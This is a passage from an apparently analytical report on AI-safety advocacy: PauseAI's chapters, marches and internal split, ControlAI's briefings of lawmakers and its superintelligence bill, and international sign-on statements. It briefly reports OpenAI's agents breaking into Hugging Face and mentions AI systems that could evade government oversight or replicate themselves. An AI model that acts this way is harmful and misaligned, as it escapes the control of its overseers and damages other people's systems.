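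3. The Australian government adopts the idea as foreign policy.
4. Washington and Beijing agree to a treaty, partly because governments such as Australia's have pressed them.
5. The treaty actually stops the companies.

Writing to politicians seems to work as a first step. One founding director of PauseAI Australia, a maths teacher with no political connections, began writing to politicians in early 2025 and has met several. A volunteer in Tasmania sent a single letter, was offered a meeting, and asked the teacher to go instead. But another of the chapter's founders spent about six hours on a first email, and a politician's assistant replied that frontier AI was outside the member's responsibilities and that no constituent had ever raised AI. The chapter now shares sample emails, compares the replies and can send an experienced volunteer to a first meeting.

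PauseAI ran into the difficulty of the second step in Brussels in February 2026. About eighty organisers from fifteen countries came for two days of training, followed by a public conference in the European Parliament with the computer scientist Stuart Russell as main speaker. Eight of the parliament's 720 members attended. One of them, Saskia Bricmont, told PauseAI that she agreed with it but needed more public support before she could act. PauseAI treats this as the best illustration of why its work matters, because experts can convince a politician but she also needs voters who will reward her for acting. Her answer may well have been sincere, but it is also a polite way for a politician to decline, and PauseAI would need to bring her the public support to find out which it was.

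Governments sometimes act without such support. PauseAI itself cites the international restrictions on human cloning, which had no mass movement behind them. But it argues that companies and governments have much stronger reasons to continue with AI than with cloning, and that a leader who restricts AI without public support can reverse the decision just as easily.

The third and fourth steps are the weakest. One potential donor thought PauseAI's strategy close to the best available, but said they were not contributing mainly because the federation has chapters in Britain and France but none in the United States or China, where the decision matters most. The donor guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it originated with American policymakers as with Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. Australian volunteers answered that their country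 is on good terms with the United States and trades heavily with China. One added that countries such as Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore could propose terms that neither power would see as surrender to the other. That is plausible, but PauseAI has no organised presence in those countries either. Australia also relies on the United States for its defence, which limits how hard it can press.

If each of the five steps had a 50% chance, the whole sequence would succeed about 3% of the time. That figure is too pessimistic in one respect, because chapters in other countries are trying at the same time and success in one could help the rest. But they would all still need the fourth step. The Australian teacher once put the chance of a pause treaty at about 15% and has since raised the estimate, though to a figure still well below 50%.

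PauseAI UK has also tried a more direct approach, which resembles the accountability politics that Keck and Sikkink describe. In August 2025 it published a letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its own safety commitments. *Time*'s report on the letter established that the company had not given the government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK points out the sequence, but nobody has shown that the letter caused the change, and the company may have had other reasons. The claim of influence is still more plausible than most in the federation's record, because the company had made a specific promise and later came closer to keeping it.

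### The London marches

Two people attended PauseAI's first protest in Britain, in 2023, its director Joseph Miller told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. About 20 came to the London protest in May 2024. In late February 2026, around 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, in what PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest anywhere.

PauseAI organised that march with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with present-day harms. Frieda Lurken, one of the group's founders, had also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug's main demand was for citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, an independent account, also estimated the peak at 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. Fournes told the marchers that they had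 different concerns but had all reached the same conclusion, to "slow down". One musician there preferred a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. Such a scheme might ban much software that poses no risk of extinction.

Accounts of how the day ended conflict. PauseAI says that at the closing assembly, people who had come because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". An attendee who broadly supports PauseAI remembers people sitting at tables of about eight and listing their worries, but no convergence. Extinction appeared on several lists because some people had believed in it before they came, and the organisers had already agreed on a pause as the march's official demand. The attendee also complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. The disagreement matters because PauseAI offered the assembly as evidence that people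 who come for present-day harms will move on to a pause.

On 21 November 2026, PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) put the turnout at "hundreds" and described placards that called AI an extinction threat. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quoted three marchers, who may not be typical. All three spoke of human extinction, and two called for a halt. The two reports share so much wording that they probably count as one source.

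PauseAI UK had said that attendance at its protests doubled roughly every seven months. At that rate, February's 300 would have become about 700 by November. But the chapter also said that half the February marchers came with Pull the Plug. Its own 150 supporters would have grown to only about 360. Reports of "hundreds" are consistent with either figure.

Pull the Plug called its own march for 5 December, starting from the same street two weeks later. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft, data centres and damage to the environment, but mentions neither extinction nor a pause. Each group may simply prefer to choose its own message, so separate marches don't prove that they have fallen out. Pull the Plug's members disrupt industry events, while PauseAI keeps to legal protest. Their supporters' concerns still overlap. One Pull the Plug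 activist told a reporter that she had joined because the catastrophic risks of AI alarmed her.

### Why people join, and whether the message drifts

One director of PauseAI Australia guesses that about half of the people who join the chapter care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. In response, the chapter keeps its message to politicians and journalists focused on extinction. When someone raises data centres, its volunteers try to stick to the facts and then return to extinction.

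PauseAI UK is more relaxed about mixing concerns. It presents lost jobs, autonomous weapons and extinction as points on one spectrum that becomes more dangerous as AI improves, and it regards the nearer risks as a step towards the furthest. It also says that having the demand in its name makes the demand harder to water down. That is probably true, but supporters can still have different reasons for wanting a pause. Someone who wants one because AI threatens illustrators' incomes may be satisfied once illustrators get paid.

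Recruitment in September 2026 may have changed the proportions. PauseAI had been receiving about 200 volunteer applications a month. According to Formosa Deportiva, sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face in July. They reached 681 the week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Foot reported that tens of thousands had signed up to the campaign in those days, so he was presumably counting something other than volunteers. People who joined because of Coxon's warning are likely to care about extinction, so the older Australian estimate may not fit them. The surge also supports PauseAI UK's view that events in AI recruit more people than campaigning does.

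Long before this, one contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* criticised the organisation's whole approach, accusing it of copying the climate movement without the scientific consensus that supports it, and of trying to build a coalition of everyone who opposes AI for any reason. Expert warnings have since multiplied, which weakens the criticism about consensus, although experts still disagree far more about AI than about climate change. The criticism about coalition-building still applies to events like the February march.

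A related objection is that more skilful political actors will take over the anger the movement gathers. In one hypothetical case, AI companies set up a self-regulatory body, get it a seat on the panel that approves research, and use it to block their rivals while continuing their own work. PauseAI replies that a clear demand, trained members and the charter make this harder. The federation might also help, as an Australian volunteer's small example suggests. The volunteer told other chapters about a suggestion for guidelines on ethical investment in AI companies. Within minutes, a representative with experience of climate campaigning warned that companies could exploit the guidelines as they had exploited green labels. One good meeting is weak evidence that the federation could resist a determined industry, but an isolated national group would lack this kind of advice.

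### The dispute over PauseAI US

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which raises its own money and has its own charity status. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile by the Future of Life Institute, she describes organising around a treaty to pause frontier AI development, which is essentially PauseAI's demand. PauseAI's website listed her among the leaders of its national chapters in early 2026, but PauseAI UK describes PauseAI US as the exception to the federation, fully independent and only informally in touch with the chapters.

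In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* on the campaign groups that faced questions afterwards. The headline used the name "Pause AI" and the photograph showed Elmore, so readers could easily have taken the federation and her organisation for one group. Both reject violence, but because they share a name, suspicion of one also falls on the other, as does credit.

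They split over how Elmore treats people who work for AI companies or associate with them. Her critics explained their complaints in an online discussion, *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. One AI safety advocate said Elmore had compared him to a defender of slavery after he went to a conference. Others objected to her call for a "Nuremberg trial" of AI company employees, including those who work on safety. One person who later joined PauseAI UK had hesitated because they assumed the whole movement endorsed her approach.

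Elmore has said, "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them." Her supporters argue that if these companies are risking everyone's life, moral condemnation is a reasonable response, and polite criticism is easy to ignore. Some also expect a harsh critic to make moderate ones seem more acceptable, which social-movement researchers call the radical flank effect. A member of her staff added that sending volunteers to meet congressional offices, not her posts, was the organisation's main priority.

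When PauseAI asked for donations in June 2026, it described PauseAI US only as a distinct organisation with different leaders and a different approach. Critics found this inadequate, since the two had developed together and still shared a name. PauseAI replied that its request had been about its own work and promised a fuller history later. In late summer it announced that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". It explained that it criticises harmful actions, not anyone's character, and that attacks on character conflict with its commitment to nonviolence. It still invited people in the United States to work with it.

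Many participants in the discussion supported the break but rejected the explanation. Several pointed out that a campaign sometimes has to judge character, such as when deciding whether to trust an executive who has broken promises. They said it made little sense to call this a form of violence. Others suspected that PauseAI was trying to reassure donors. A simpler explanation for the wording is that PauseAI wanted a general rule to avoid publishing a list of one person's offences.

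This was a dispute about tone between two groups with the same demand. Wong's advice to leave tactics to national groups came from organisations whose central body could discipline a section that went too far. PauseAI Global can revoke a chapter's licence, but PauseAI US is outside the charter. Yudkowsky wrote that in PauseAI's position he would probably rename his organisation to escape the association. The federation would then lose three years of recognition and a name that states its demand. If it keeps the name, it will share it with another organisation in the country where most frontier companies are based, and have no chapter of its own there.

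### Money

PauseAI says it has spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or roughly $200,000 a year for the whole international organisation. Its earlier appeals were small. PauseAI sought €21,000 in matched donations for volunteers' stipends and small grants in *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes*.

In June 2026 it announced that its money would run out in October. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned and $3.5 million to expand on every front. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. Its money from PauseAI Global was due to end earlier, in June, and by that month it had raised about £5,000 from individuals.

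Neither organisation closed. Soon after the June appeal, PauseAI reported a promised donation that should keep it going for two more months, which moved the deadline to December. Fournes was still speaking to the press as chief executive in early October, and PauseAI UK organised the November march. The march does not show that the money problem is over, because volunteers can organise one without a paid director, and PauseAI had planned to become a volunteer network again if its money ran out. PauseAI Australia had already said that its work would continue without the central organisation, though it would lose advice and materials. It is unclear whether the people who joined in September have given enough to pay PauseAI Global's staff beyond the end of the year.

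## ControlAI: taking a British lobbying method abroad

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments everywhere to ban the development of superintelligence. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, runs it with a small paid staff who brief lawmakers one at a time. They began in Britain in late 2024 and have since taken the method to Canada, the United States and Germany. By March 2026 a team of fewer than 15 had briefed 279 lawmakers (ControlAI, 2026). PauseAI doubts that such briefings achieve much without organised voters behind them.

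### From a cold email to an amendment

The method has four steps:

1. Staff write to every member of a legislature, without relying on existing contacts.
2. They brief the members who agree to meet, and say directly that superintelligence could cause human extinction.
3. They ask each member to sign a short public statement.
4. They help supporters ask parliamentary questions, hold debates and propose amendments or bills.

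García Martínez leads ControlAI's British work and describes it in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, all but 14 to politicians in person. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to find, because nobody else had yet taken the risk of signing. The number of supporters then grew steadily to 40 or 50, after which they began introducing their colleagues. She gives every party the same message, because lawmakers talk to each other and would notice any differences. After one parliamentarian complained that they would probably go home "very aware and still not know what to do", she began suggesting next steps earlier in the meeting.

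Several MPs and parliamentary staff who saw the draft statement said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word, and by December 2025 more than 100 lawmakers had signed, as California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported. The Seismic Foundation's advice to lead with everyday harms may still be right for the general public, but it doesn't seem to work for politicians in private meetings.

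The wording of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* probably helped. It opens by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. A lawmaker can sign that without personally predicting extinction. Signatories themselves say only that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and they call on Britain to deliver its promised regulation of the most powerful AI systems. Labour made that promise before it took office, so its MPs could sign without opposing their party.

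The British statement doesn't mention a ban. García Martínez says ControlAI began calling for one later, as lawmakers came to understand the problem. The signatures therefore aren't evidence of support for a ban, the group's central demand.

### How quickly support grew

About 48.5% of the British lawmakers whom ControlAI briefs go on to support its campaign, excluding those who signed before or without a meeting. Lawmakers who accept a briefing are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the invitation, so the rate would likely fall if ControlAI could brief everyone.

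By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and about 7% of all MPs had signed. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings, which at a 48.5% success rate would account for about 80 signatures. The rest presumably came through colleagues, constituents or direct requests, which fits García Martínez's account of supporters recruiting one another.

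Her claim that the message is spreading "faster and faster" fits the supporter figures less well. ControlAI passed 100 supporters after about 13 months of systematic briefing, or nearly eight a month, and then added about five a month until May. At the end of July the reported total was still "more than 125". Growth may have slowed because staff moved from collecting signatures to working on legislation.

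### The comparison with eight British campaigns

The main evaluation of this work is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's recruitment, staffing and starting advantages with those of eight other British campaigns. They chose campaigns for a variety of causes, including climate change, Palestine and a referendum on the European Union. They concluded that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed, with only about three people briefing British politicians, and that it was among the most cost-effective ways to help prevent extinction by AI.

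The authors are not independent of ControlAI. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff helped found and which collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also supplied part of the data and commented on a draft. The authors disclose this and invite criticism, but they still chose the comparison campaigns and judged how demanding each request was. They rate ControlAI's request as "high", which seems generous for a statement asking a government to keep its promise.

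The ranking also depends on who counts as a lawmaker. The monthly rates below follow from the evaluation's own totals.

| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Time taken | All lawmakers per month | MPs per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 7.8 | About 2.9 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | About 12 months | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | About 5.5 years | 3.7 | 2.9 |

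Among MPs alone, ControlAI recruited no faster than Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. The evaluation also starts its count in December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. If the count starts in September, ControlAI's overall rate falls to about six a month, below that of the People's Pledge.

Other campaigns have recruited MPs faster, but ControlAI arguably had a harder job. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a friendly press and a public that already wanted a referendum, and Zero Hour began after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. ControlAI often had to explain what superintelligence was. Its three people, who had no contacts in Parliament, did remarkably well to win over about 47 MPs on such a subject.

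ControlAI compares less well with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a campaign for a climate law that began in May 2005. In that campaign, 412 MPs signed a motion in support. Such a signature commits an MP to very little, but the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. At a similar age, ControlAI had two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment that the Commons had not yet considered. The Big Ask also had at least 120 staff and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs, so it may be better evidence for PauseAI's view of organised voters than for ControlAI's method. ControlAI also has an email tool, but according to the evaluation, the 10,000 or so emails from its British subscribers led to only five to ten signatures.

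lgonza and the co-author also counted ministers' declared meetings about AI from late 2024 to the end of 2025. Companies and other supporters of the industry had at least 530, while ControlAI had about one. The authors acknowledge that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI aims at ordinary members of Parliament. But ministers decide government policy, and most of what they hear about AI comes from the industry.

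### One threat in three statements

ControlAI changed more than the name of the country when it took its statement abroad.

| | Britain | Canada | Germany (English page, April 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs protection | No nationality named | Canadians, "at home and abroad" | Germans, "at home and abroad" |
| What superintelligence threatens | National and global security | National security, human oversight and international stability | Same as the Canadian text |
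| What the country should do | Regulate the most powerful AI at home | Negotiate an international ban with verification | Unclear, because the text gives this task to "Canada" |
| Listed supporters | 125 (May 2026) | 13 entries, one for a whole party (June 2026) | 1 (April 2026) |

All three texts present superintelligence as a threat to national security and attribute the warning about extinction to experts. They differ mainly in the remedy. The Canadian text proposes a "trust but verify" regime, a phrase Ronald Reagan made famous in arms talks with the Soviet Union, and gives Canada the role of negotiator, while the British text gives Britain no diplomatic role.

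The English-language version of the German page was evidently adapted from the other two, because it told Canada to negotiate on behalf of Germans and invited members of the House of Lords to sign. It may have been an unfinished draft, and it is unclear whether ControlAI later corrected it. The mistakes are not reliable evidence of what ControlAI's one staff member in Germany told politicians there or how that person worded it.

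Lobbyregister's *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* (2026) is an entry that ControlAI's American company filed in Germany's public register of lobbyists on 19 January. Its title could mean either "safe" or "secure" AI development, and its stated aim was to reduce risks through safety standards and oversight. It did not mention extinction or a ban, which makes it much milder than the campaign statement. But this is weak evidence that ControlAI softened its message for Germans, because this version of the entry was current for less than nine hours and people tend to write blandly on official forms.

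The most unusual signature on ControlAI's Canadian statement is that of Martin Champoux, who signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois", a party that runs candidates only in Quebec and wants the province to become independent. ControlAI had recruited British lawmakers individually, but Champoux's signature added a party of about twenty MPs. This suits a parliament where parties usually act together. ControlAI had also made itself accessible to a Quebec party by offering the statement in French and having Samuel Buteau, a researcher who came from Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, lead its Canadian work.

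The Bloc's MPs endorsed a text about protecting Canadians, so the patriotic wording apparently didn't deter them. But a party's signature is weaker evidence of what each MP believes than an individual's, because a party can sign when only a few of its MPs have thought about the subject. This matters because ControlAI's strategy depends on lawmakers understanding the danger well enough to accept real sacrifices to prevent it. The Bloc is also in opposition, so it would not have to negotiate the ban. Three MPs from the governing Liberal Party had signed by June, but only as individuals.

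### National security as a frame

National security appeals partly because it offers an answer to the race argument. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, wrote in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right", dangerous to whoever built it, rather than a weapon a country could wield. If that is true, a country gains nothing by building it first. But the argument depends on nobody being able to control such a system. A government that thinks its own engineers might control it could conclude, from the same concern for security, that it should build it before its rivals do.

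The frame can also lead to more AI development at home. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who helps lead the British campaign, was interviewed for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) shortly after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. She complained that Britain relied entirely on American and Chinese models. She said success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat, with guardrails, and "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". These aims are compatible if the money goes to kinds of AI other than superintelligence. But a minister could easily fund the investment and postpone the guardrails, a new form of Merry's resonance dilemma.

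Campaigners adapt the wording of the frame to each country. Sobel told the Commons that "we need to take back control", using the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, warned of a threat to "the sovereignty of every nation, America included". In January 2026 Lord Fairfax opened a debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), with a warning about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". The warning came from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, which makes it harder to dismiss as science fiction than if it had come from a campaign group.

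ControlAI even uses this frame in its legal definition of superintelligence. Its *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can disable or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Another country could adopt this definition by changing the names of the institutions. The bill would make it a crime to develop such a system intentionally or recklessly. Individuals could go to prison for life, and companies could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever is more.

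Miotti says the campaign is "not about AI in general", but the bill also covers steps towards superintelligence. It would ban companies from deliberately and materially improving a model's ability to hack computers on its own, and from letting AI systems do much of the company's AI research without human approval at each stage. These rules would restrict a good deal of work at frontier companies long before anyone built a superintelligence, so ControlAI's ban may be fairly close in practice to PauseAI's pause.

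### What has crossed borders

In March 2026 ControlAI wrote that its early results "show that our playbook can be replicated across borders". This is largely true for getting meetings. By June, one employee in Canada had briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. By May, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff in the United States had met 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. ControlAI gave no separate total for Germany, but said in March that it had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany combined.

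The claim is weaker for signatures. Excluding the Bloc's joint endorsement, 12 Canadian lawmakers had signed by June, about a tenth of those briefed, compared with about half in Britain. The Canadian statement is newer and asks for much more, so the difference may reflect the statement rather than the country. Germany had one listed supporter, Matthias David Mieves.

No government had adopted ControlAI's main demand by late 2026, not even the one in Britain, where the campaign is oldest. On 18 March a cross-party group of MPs led by Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, to a cyber-security bill. The amendment would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. When asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed instead to a bill intended to make regulation support growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*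 (2026). That summer the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. Berger called this significant, but nobody has shown that ControlAI caused it.

Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill on 8 September. The government said the same day that a ban was not the "right approach", though it was considering narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). It soon rejected the emergency shutdown power as well. A spokesperson quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* said that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is a fair objection to a purely national law, but Sobel's bill would also have obliged Britain to seek an international ban.

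More than 70 MPs and peers then asked Burnham to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). This is probably the campaign's best result so far, because these lawmakers asked for a ban even after the government had refused one. But in October, ministers were struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). The bill's second reading was scheduled for 13 November, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said it was likely to make little progress without government support.

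ControlAI says its work in Canada led to a series of parliamentary hearings, and its staff have testified to committees of both houses. Its account of the campaign records no change in government policy.

ControlAI is strictly non-partisan in the United States and has shared a draft ban with congressional offices in both parties. But the legislators who introduced a ban in late September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, are both on the left. ControlAI advised on their bill, according to a *Time* report quoted in a hostile RedState article, *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026). Their version also differs from the British one. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a permanent ban on superintelligence combined with a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal department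 has written safety rules. Republicans and Democrats have cooperated on a more modest proposal, July's AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their own systems.

Events may explain the sudden interest better than briefings do. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* links the rush of proposals in September to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the attack on Hugging Face. A policy adviser quoted there said it was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". ControlAI can still claim it was prepared. By May it had drafted a bill, given it to Downing Street and begun looking for an MP to introduce it, so supporters had a text ready when the attack made the subject urgent.

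The American bills were still in committee in November, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari said a pause and a ban should top the party's agenda (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). Supporters will have to reintroduce the bills when the new Congress meets in January, and President Trump, who opposes such restrictions, could veto them.

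## Global statements and their use by national groups

PauseAI and ControlAI have to find supporters one country at a time, and a sign-on statement makes this faster. Once well-known people in many countries have signed a short text, a national group can show the list to its own government. PauseAI has signed one such text, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, signed it as an individual.

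The call for AI red lines was published on 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened its new session. Two non-profits manage it, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. The signatories ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The call launched with more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The list later grew to more than 300 people and 90 organisations.

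The Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* a month later. The institute's 2023 pause letter had no impact on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder. The new statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in". It mentions extinction only in a separate paragraph of context, as one concern among several.

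Anyone can sign the second statement, and the Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day. The statement's counter has shown 71,390, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō, while PauseAI's German site lists more than 130,000. The two totals may come from different dates.

| | Red Lines call | Superintelligence Statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may sign | People and organisations "of significant standing or achievement" | Anyone |
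| Who should act | Governments, by agreement | Not stated |
| What they should forbid | Dangerous uses and behaviours, to be chosen later | Developing superintelligence |
| Deadline | End of 2026 | None |
| What would lift the ban | Not stated | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |

The Red Lines call also has a French version, the *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*. Its opening lines describe the promise of AI for "human progress" instead of "human wellbeing", and list the manipulation of people, including children, before disinformation among the dangers. These are small translation choices, and nothing in those lines adapts the argument for a French audience.

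### Why opponents can sign the same text

The Superintelligence Statement's signatories include Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser and also represented the United States at the United Nations. Bannon is hostile to international institutions, but both could sign because the demand doesn't mention a treaty, an agency or any particular government.

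The Red Lines signatories disagree more sharply. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who says it is wrong to work for the AI companies, signed the same text as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki could sign without promising anything about OpenAI's next model, because the organisers don't endorse any specific red line. The text also suits people who care mainly about present-day harms. It lists disinformation, unemployment and human-rights violations, and warns that people may lose control of AI, but does not use the word "extinction".

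Signatories also sometimes accept wording they would not have chosen. According to thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have written a different statement on superintelligence but signed this one because he didn't want to split over small differences. The drone campaigners whom Nylen studied failed to agree on a joint text partly because they were trying to write it together, whereas people who are given a finished text only have to decide whether to sign it.

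The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "common knowledge" of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. A list of names is useful for this because, as ControlAI found, few politicians want to sign first. A politician who sees both Bannon and Rice on the list has less reason to fear looking eccentric or partisan.

### What the signatories have not agreed on

Supporters of the Superintelligence Statement disagree about what it asks for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it a moratorium, and Bloomberg called it a ban in the headline of *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call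 for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Russell's description will seem fair if scientists soon learn to build superintelligence safely, but the prohibition will be permanent if they never do.

Both conditions are hard to apply. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), where he seems to have been explaining the statement to German readers, Russell admitted that nobody can easily define "safe" for AI, as one can for an aeroplane. He also spoke of AGI, which usually means AI about as capable as a person, so the prohibition he described would start earlier than one on superintelligence. On public buy-in, the signatories don't say which country's public has to agree or how to measure agreement. The institute's supporting poll covered only Americans, 5% of whom favoured unregulated development.

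The Red Lines organisers leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats, but they offer ten examples of possible red lines. Some are fairly clear, such as never letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons, but others would need long negotiation. One would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This could mean that nobody may build a system able to copy itself without being told to, or that a company may build one if a person approves. The first reading might rule out much frontier development, while the second might change very little.

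Press coverage can make a vague text seem more definite than it is. *Nobelpreisträger fordern "rote Linien" für Künstliche Intelligenz*, a German-language report from the Swiss news agency AWP, attributes the examples of nuclear arsenals, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance to the letter itself. The examples actually come from the accompanying answers to common questions, where the organisers warn that signatories may not share every view expressed.

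The organisers also suggest how enforcement might work. A treaty would set common rules, national regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations, and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check compliance. They leave open whether a group of willing countries or the whole General Assembly would negotiate the treaty, and the two might produce very different lists of prohibitions.

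Some letters are more detailed. In October 2026 about 300 experts from 27 countries, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for independent checks on new models, international testing standards, test environments cut off from the internet by default, and a legal duty to report AI systems that get out of control (Ersen (2026), in *Forscher fordern strengere Regulierung von KI-Modellen*). Anyone can check whether a government has introduced a reporting duty. The letter drew about as many signatories as the Red Lines call, so detail need not deter experts, at least after the attack on Hugging Face had shown what the measures were for. It would probably deter some of the politicians and celebrities who gave the Superintelligence Statement its political range.

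A letter can also call on a single government to act. Keystone-SDA's *Über 1000 Experten fordern KI-Bremsmechanismus* reported that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the United States in July to join international work on ways to control the pace of AI.

### The 2026 deadline

The Red Lines call has a deadline, so people can hold governments and the organisers to it. Someone who had read only the call would expect a finished agreement with enforcement, but the organisers plan to seek much less. By the end of 2026, they would like either a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers that starts negotiations. Either would be a real diplomatic achievement.

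The plan included two earlier steps. States could have endorsed a first set of red lines at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. Instead, leaders "struck a careful balance", and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for responsible frameworks and wider access to AI (Kapoor (2026), in *India AI summit*). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, promoted a new scientific panel at the summit that he said would "make human control a technical reality" (Forster (2026), in *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI as leaders weigh message*). The organisers had hoped this panel would publish a brief on which red lines inspectors could verify. Their own account of progress lists a workshop in Delhi but no endorsement by states.

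The second step was a UN meeting in Geneva in July, which could have summarised red lines in its final document. Later in the year, stol.it's *UNO* reported that an Austrian diplomat at the UN was still saying states must agree on common red lines, so they evidently hadn't.

The organisers judge their progress more favourably. They say the initiative has "sustained momentum", and cite contact with diplomats from over twenty countries and six workshops in six months. At every workshop, they report, the same six dangers came up independently:

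- help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

This is useful preparation for a treaty. It is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because the organisers of the events presumably influenced what people discussed. Government representatives took part, but agreeing on a list of dangers at a workshop doesn't commit a state to ban anything.

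Some of their other evidence is worse. They list Pope Francis's support for binding guardrails among developments since the launch, but he died five months before the launch. They also point out that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance. The recommendation isn't binding, and some of the governments that adopted it run large surveillance systems, so it shows that agreement on a red line may change little.

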